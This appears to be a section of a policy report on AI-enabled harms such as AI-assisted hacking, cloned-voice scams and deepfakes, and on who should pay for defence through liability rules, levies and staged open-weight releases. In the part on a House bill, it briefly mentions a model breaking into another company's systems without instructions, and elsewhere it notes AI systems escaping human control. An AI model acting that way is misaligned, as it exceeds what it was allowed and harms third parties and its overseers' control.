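Effective advice is of limited use to an organisation that can't follow it in time. Verizon found that outside suppliers took close to eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and wrongly set permissions, and that only 23% had fully fixed gaps in their use of multifactor authentication. By late September, about five and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of a similar kind. A supplier that began repairs on the day of the announcement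 and took eight months would have been exposed for about two and a half months. The exposed period was longer in practice, because attackers didn't need a model that strong and were already misusing ARTEX by August.

Following the advice would not have protected some victims. A company may lose data when attackers break into its cloud provider, even if its own systems are up to date. The company can ask about the provider's security and share less data with it, but it can't install the provider's patches.

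The NCSC expects defenders to keep a lasting advantage because they control their own systems and can change them. But David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, since automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The UK government has begun using AI to search its own networks. A project planned as a four-week trial found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical, and the government expanded it. Those problems add to the list that staff already have to fix.

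Both the NCSC's reassurance and the doubts about it are reasonable. The standard defences work against the attacks seen so far, but the new models left many organisations too little time to adopt them. A few extra months would have helped organisations already working on the problem more than those that had put off basic repairs for years, which Horne called doing "tech on the cheap".

### The adaptation dates

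Anthropic held its model back, which allowed the first response to come before such models were available without controls. That response came mainly from organisations that make and maintain software, but many users installed the fixes no faster than before. The date of the first large harm is uncertain because AI's share of the Japanese breaches is unknown.

| Adaptation date | AI-assisted attacks on software |
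|---|---|
| Uncontrolled availability | July 2026 for ARTEX; by late September 2026 for an open-weight model with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview |
| First large documented harm | October 2026, with Japan's surge in breaches, if AI played a large part in it |
| First institution-wide response | April 2026, when Anthropic's partners began searching their software with Mythos Preview |
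| Binding duty or standard in force | 10 June 2026 for US federal agencies, which have until 7 December to start meeting the new repair deadlines; not established for hospitals, utilities or private firms |

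## Who should bear the cost of defence

When a hospital installs security updates, a school holds oral exams or a bank refunds a scam victim, it is paying for defence against tools that someone else built. Some researchers think these institutions should do most of the defending, because they can stop misuse that an AI company can't. Others think this arrangement excuses the AI companies. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the institution best placed to stop a harm doesn't have to be the one that pays for stopping it.

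### The case for downstream defence

The argument for resilience starts with how quickly AI capabilities spread. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central, with alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer and users intend) as only one part of a broad set of defences. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restricting access gains only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for when the restriction fails.

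The measured lags on hacking support this, but a few months can help defenders a lot, as their early access to Mythos Preview showed. Fast spread is therefore a reason both to prepare and to hold a dangerous model back while others prepare.

Controls on models also block good uses. A programmer looking for flaws in a hospital's software needs the same help from a model as a criminal planning to attack it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that if every model refused to help, defenders would lose the tool while determined attackers trained their own. Encryption software is a precedent. The US government once restricted its export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

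This argument is strong against a ban but weaker against selective access. A provider that checks who its customers are can serve defenders and refuse people it doesn't know, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview. However, a list of trusted customers is likely to favour large, well-known organisations.

Downstream institutions also often have context that a model lacks. A bank can see that a customer is sending her savings to a new account, while the model that cloned a voice for the call received only a script. A developer could give its models more context, such as each user's search history, to help them judge intent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would break the basic security rule of giving a system access only to what it needs, and would expose more private data to theft.

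But some institutions have much more context than others. A school marking an essay typed at home has little more context than the chatbot had. In the Grok case, the provider had more context than anyone downstream.

### The case against

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". They object to restricting what companies release partly because the burden falls on people who build tools rather than on the criminals who misuse them. But schools and hospitals aren't responsible for the misuse either, and they didn't build the tools or earn money from selling them.

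A company that doesn't pay for a harm has little financial reason to prevent it. Most of the voice-cloning products that Consumer Reports examined, for example, had no real consent check. A proper check would have cost the companies money and driven away customers, while most of the savings would have gone to strangers and their banks. Narayanan and Kapoor see this problem in social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and market pressure has not made companies careful enough. They contrast it with transport, where a crash damages the manufacturer's reputation at once. Even in transport, people did not hold carmakers responsible for safety in the industry's early decades.

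The burden also falls on people who can't pass it on. A large bank can spread fraud losses over millions of customers, but a school has to find staff time for oral exams within its existing budget. An open-source maintainer may repair flaws for free, and a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude of her bears the harm herself. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restrictions on AI companies are "morally satisfying" because they put the burden on the companies that create the risk.

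Finally, downstream defences tend to arrive after someone has been hurt. The US duty to remove sexual deepfakes took effect more than two and a half years after the school case that led to it. A similar delay in defending against a pathogen could do far more harm.

### Harms that nobody can absorb

No institution can make up for a pandemic the way a bank can refund £5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, as they have tried to do with nuclear material. This approach, called nonproliferation, has three parts. Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling. Developers would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI companies would get incentives to detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

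Toner breaks the usual reasoning into five steps:

1. AI is getting better at coding and science.
2. At some point it could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new pathogen.
3. Some people will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them at present, and a single attack could kill thousands or millions.
5. The only solution is therefore to prevent wide access to such models.

She accepts all of these except the last. Pandemics differ from scams at the fourth step. A defence that stopped 99% of scams would be a great success, but if it were equally effective against pandemics, ten independent attempts to start one would still have a nearly 10% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

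Toner argues that restrictions can't hold as a given capability gets cheaper. Chip controls can limit who builds the largest models, which may need hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. She would rather invest in defences that work whatever tools the attacker has, such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill, which gives defenders several later chances to stop it.

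Toner and the people who call for nonproliferation disagree less than it sounds. She favours delaying open releases and thinks all three parts of the nonproliferation plan could have a place in a broader strategy. When she presses them, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two rather than a permanent restriction.

She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. It doesn't cover AI systems escaping human control, a problem humanity has no experience with. If several new threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

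How long to delay a model's public release should therefore depend on the harm it could do. A vaccine against many strains could take years to develop, far longer than open-weight models usually take to catch up. An extra six months before the release of a model that can help make a pathogen could justify large sacrifices, while the same delay for a model that writes better essays would justify almost none.

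### The cheapest cost avoider

For more ordinary harms, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, regardless of moral blame. That party then has a reason to compare the price of each precaution with the losses it would prevent.

Suppose a country loses £5 million a year to scams in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative and asks for a bank transfer. Each party can take one precaution. All the figures are invented.

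| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Precaution plus remaining losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | £0 | 0% | £5.0 million |
| AI provider | Check that the speaker consents to the cloning | £0.8 million | 10% | £5.3 million |
| Bank | Question and delay risky payments | £1.0 million | 50% | £3.5 million |
| Telephone company | Block calls from faked numbers | £0.4 million | 30% | £3.9 million |
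| Customers | Hang up and call the relative back | £2.0 million | 30% | £5.5 million |

The customers' cost is the time and annoyance of checking innocent calls. If only one party is to pay, the bank is the best choice because the total cost would be the lowest in the table. The bank would spend £1 million to avoid £2.5 million in refunds. The telephone company's precaution costs less per pound of losses prevented, but it stops far fewer scams.

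The provider's check prevents little because scammers can switch to another product or an open-source tool. Even if the law made the provider pay for every scam, the provider would have no reason to introduce the check, which costs £800,000 and saves only £500,000. It would either pay the victims or stop offering voice cloning, even to people who have lost their voices to illness. Liability can therefore compensate victims without preventing many scams when it falls on a party that can do little to stop them.

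These answers depend on the technology. If only a few companies could build a convincing cloning tool and consent checks stopped 60% of scams, the total with the provider's check would be £2.8 million, and the provider would be the cheapest cost avoider. xAI was clearly the cheapest cost avoider in the Grok case, because it could stop the images by changing one product.

Calabresi also considered who could bear a loss most easily. A £5,000 loss might be a large part of one customer's savings, while a bank can spread it over all its customers. This is a reason to refund victims even if they could have prevented the scam with a phone call.

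### When to share the cost

If the bank pays for everything, the telephone company has no reason to block faked numbers, even though doing so would reduce the total cost. If the bank's and the telephone company's precautions have independent effects, using both cuts losses to £5 million × 0.5 × 0.7 = £1.75 million. Adding £1.4 million for the precautions gives a total of £3.15 million, which is £350,000 less than with the bank's precaution alone.

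The bank could pay the telephone company to block the calls. This is harder to arrange in a country with dozens of banks and telephone companies, because each bank would prefer the others to pay.

Splitting the losses equally doesn't solve the problem in this example. Once the bank has acted, blocking faked numbers would prevent another £750,000 in losses. The telephone company would save only half of that, £375,000, but blocking costs £400,000, so the company wouldn't block them.

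A better rule makes each company's liability depend on whether it took its own precaution. If the telephone company had to cover all the remaining losses whenever it failed to block faked numbers, it would spend the £400,000 on blocking them to avoid a £2.5 million bill. Singapore's rule for phishing scams works like this, but the customer can still end up paying. A country could avoid that by having the bank refund the customer first and then recover the money from any company that neglected its duty.

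Shared liability works better than making one company liable when several companies control different precautions, can't easily bargain with one another, and would each lose more by skipping a precaution than by taking it. It works worse when the shares are too small to make any company act, or when the companies spend more on arguing about fault than they save. The UK's equal split of refunds between sending and receiving banks probably worked because many receiving banks could make cheap improvements.

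### Does liability make institutions act sooner?

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson compared how the US and Britain handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the US, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without access to its systems. According to Anderson, British banks became careless and eventually suffered an epidemic of fraud, while American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

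The British rule could be hard on honest customers. In the 1990s a police constable complained about withdrawals he said he hadn't made, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996, after his building society refused to let the defence's expert examine its systems.

Anderson's comparison is suggestive but far from a controlled experiment, because the two countries' banks differed in many other ways. Still, it makes a lack of money an unlikely explanation for the British banks' problem. British banks had less reason to look for faults while they could blame customers for them.

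During the American switch to chip cards, Visa changed who paid for fraud when counterfeit cards were used in shops. Criminals could easily copy a card's magnetic stripe, but the chip was far harder to copy. The bank that issued the card had usually paid for this fraud. Under a rule Visa announced in 2011, the shop would generally pay from 1 October 2015 if the card had a chip and the shop couldn't read it.

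Visa counted 392,000 US shops that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.1 million at the end of 2018. Counterfeit fraud fell by 76% at the upgraded shops. Filling stations are a useful comparison because the card networks postponed the rule for their pumps from 2017 to April 2021, and many stations delayed their upgrades too.

Liability seems to have worked, but slowly. Shops had four years' notice, and most still weren't ready when the change took effect. At that pace, a rule announced when a dangerous closed model came out would take effect years after the release of an open-weight equivalent. Banks can usually change software faster than shops can replace card terminals, but even the UK's refund rule came long after someone first used a cloned voice to fool a bank.

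Some fraud also moved online, where the chip doesn't help. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The total rose, although growth in online shopping would have caused some of the increase anyway.

The rule also penalised shops that had tried to comply. In a 2016 lawsuit, a Florida grocer said it had installed chip readers before the deadline but was still waiting for the payment industry to certify them. In the meantime, it had to pay for dozens of disputed purchases. A school or small hospital could end up in the same position if a law made it liable before it could get the staff or equipment it needed.

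### Moving costs back to AI developers

Several proposals in the US Congress would put more of the cost on AI developers, but none is law. A Senate draft from September 2026 would give AI companies a duty of care, generally a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Victims could therefore lose some protections while gaining others.

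On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as an attempt to clarify when developers are liable for harm their AI agents cause.

Three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The outline includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

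The word "unintended" could limit whom this part of the bill helps. It would cover a model that breaks into another company's systems without instructions, and Jacobs mentions such incidents. But when a scammer clones a voice, the software does what its user wants, so the victim would gain little unless the final text defines "unintended" broadly. Civil penalties wouldn't help the victim directly either, because they normally go to the government.

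Victims of Grok's image editing have sued under existing law. One suit, filed in New York in January 2026, treats the chatbot as a defective product. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is unsettled whether that protection covers a picture made by the platform's own AI model.

These are relatively easy cases for victims because the same company ran the model and the platform. Someone harmed with an open-weight model would first have to find out which model the abuser used, then show that its developer could have prevented the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor write that liability has important limits, including uncertainty about what caused a harm and the risk of discouraging useful technology.

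### Moving costs across to platforms

The FTC's September 2026 inquiry into its impersonation rule concerns the platforms that carry scammers' adverts. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency as saying that advertising tools have let technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". Platforms profit from making adverts more effective whether or not the advertiser is legitimate, according to the notice quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026).

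A letter to Meta from the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a group of members of Congress, cites a Reuters report on Meta's internal estimate that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, came from scams and other adverts that broke its rules. Meta's own assessments also linked its platforms to roughly a third of successful scams in the US. According to the letter, Meta left high-risk adverts up unless it was very certain they were scams.

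That policy makes commercial sense under the current rules. A platform loses revenue when it removes an honest advert by mistake, but victims and banks bear most of the loss when it leaves a scam up. If the platform had to pay part of that loss, it would have a reason to act on weaker evidence. But it would also remove more honest adverts, and small businesses would bear some of the cost.

The EU has gone further than the FTC. Under its provisional agreement on payments, a platform that knows about a scam and doesn't remove it would have to reimburse the bank that refunded the victim. The FTC's notice is an early step towards a rule, so any new American duty could be years away.

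Lawsuits and refunds do little for schools, which mostly lose staff time and can't tie each suspicious essay to a particular chatbot. A levy on AI companies could pay for exam supervisors, or for specialists to check bug reports, without anyone having to prove which model caused which harm. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, and a government could fund defence the same way. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same, and it would be hard to collect from a foreign developer that gives its model away.

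### Making open release depend on resilience

Developers can also bear some of the cost by waiting to publish a model's weights. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the safety organisation Concordia AI developed with Z.AI, bases this decision on four factors:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what rules people will use the model.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm with it.
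- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do after a skilled attacker has modified it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The risk a release creates depends on the environment, the threats and the model's capability, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable next year, after hospitals and power companies have repaired their software.

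The framework has three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model before Z.AI offered it more widely and then published the weights. This gave some defenders a head start, but later tests by Anthropic's researchers showed that it did not produce lasting safeguards.

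Resilience is very hard to measure. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, which leaves much discretion to a developer that may be eager to publish. A country can also be well prepared for one harm and badly prepared for another. British banks, for example, refund most of the money in eligible scam claims, while many British universities still set unsupervised online exams.

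It is also unclear whose resilience should count, since people in every country can download the weights. If the developer waits for the least prepared country, it may never publish. If it goes by average resilience, the countries with the weakest defences bear the most harm. Those countries may also lose the most from a delay, because a free model that runs on local computers can help defenders who can't afford a closed one.

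Some parts of resilience, such as the time it takes to write and install a security fix, are easier to measure than others. A developer whose model is good at finding security flaws could give defenders access and then wait at least that long, about 57 days on recent figures, before publishing the weights. Many organisations would still be unprotected then, so a stricter rule might make the developer wait until 90% of hospitals and power companies have installed the most urgent fixes.

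Other goals are much harder to turn into a release condition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such goals as the public's ability to recognise AI scams and institutions' ability to recover from disruption. A developer could survey people about scams, but a good score wouldn't show how they would react to a scam call that imitated their child's voice.

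Even a perfect measure would bind only the developers that chose to use it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also want developers to publish weights only with credible evidence that they can control the risks, and governments to invest in public readiness at the same time. But they point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Without a common rule, careful developers lose users by waiting, and hospitals and schools may gain very little time.
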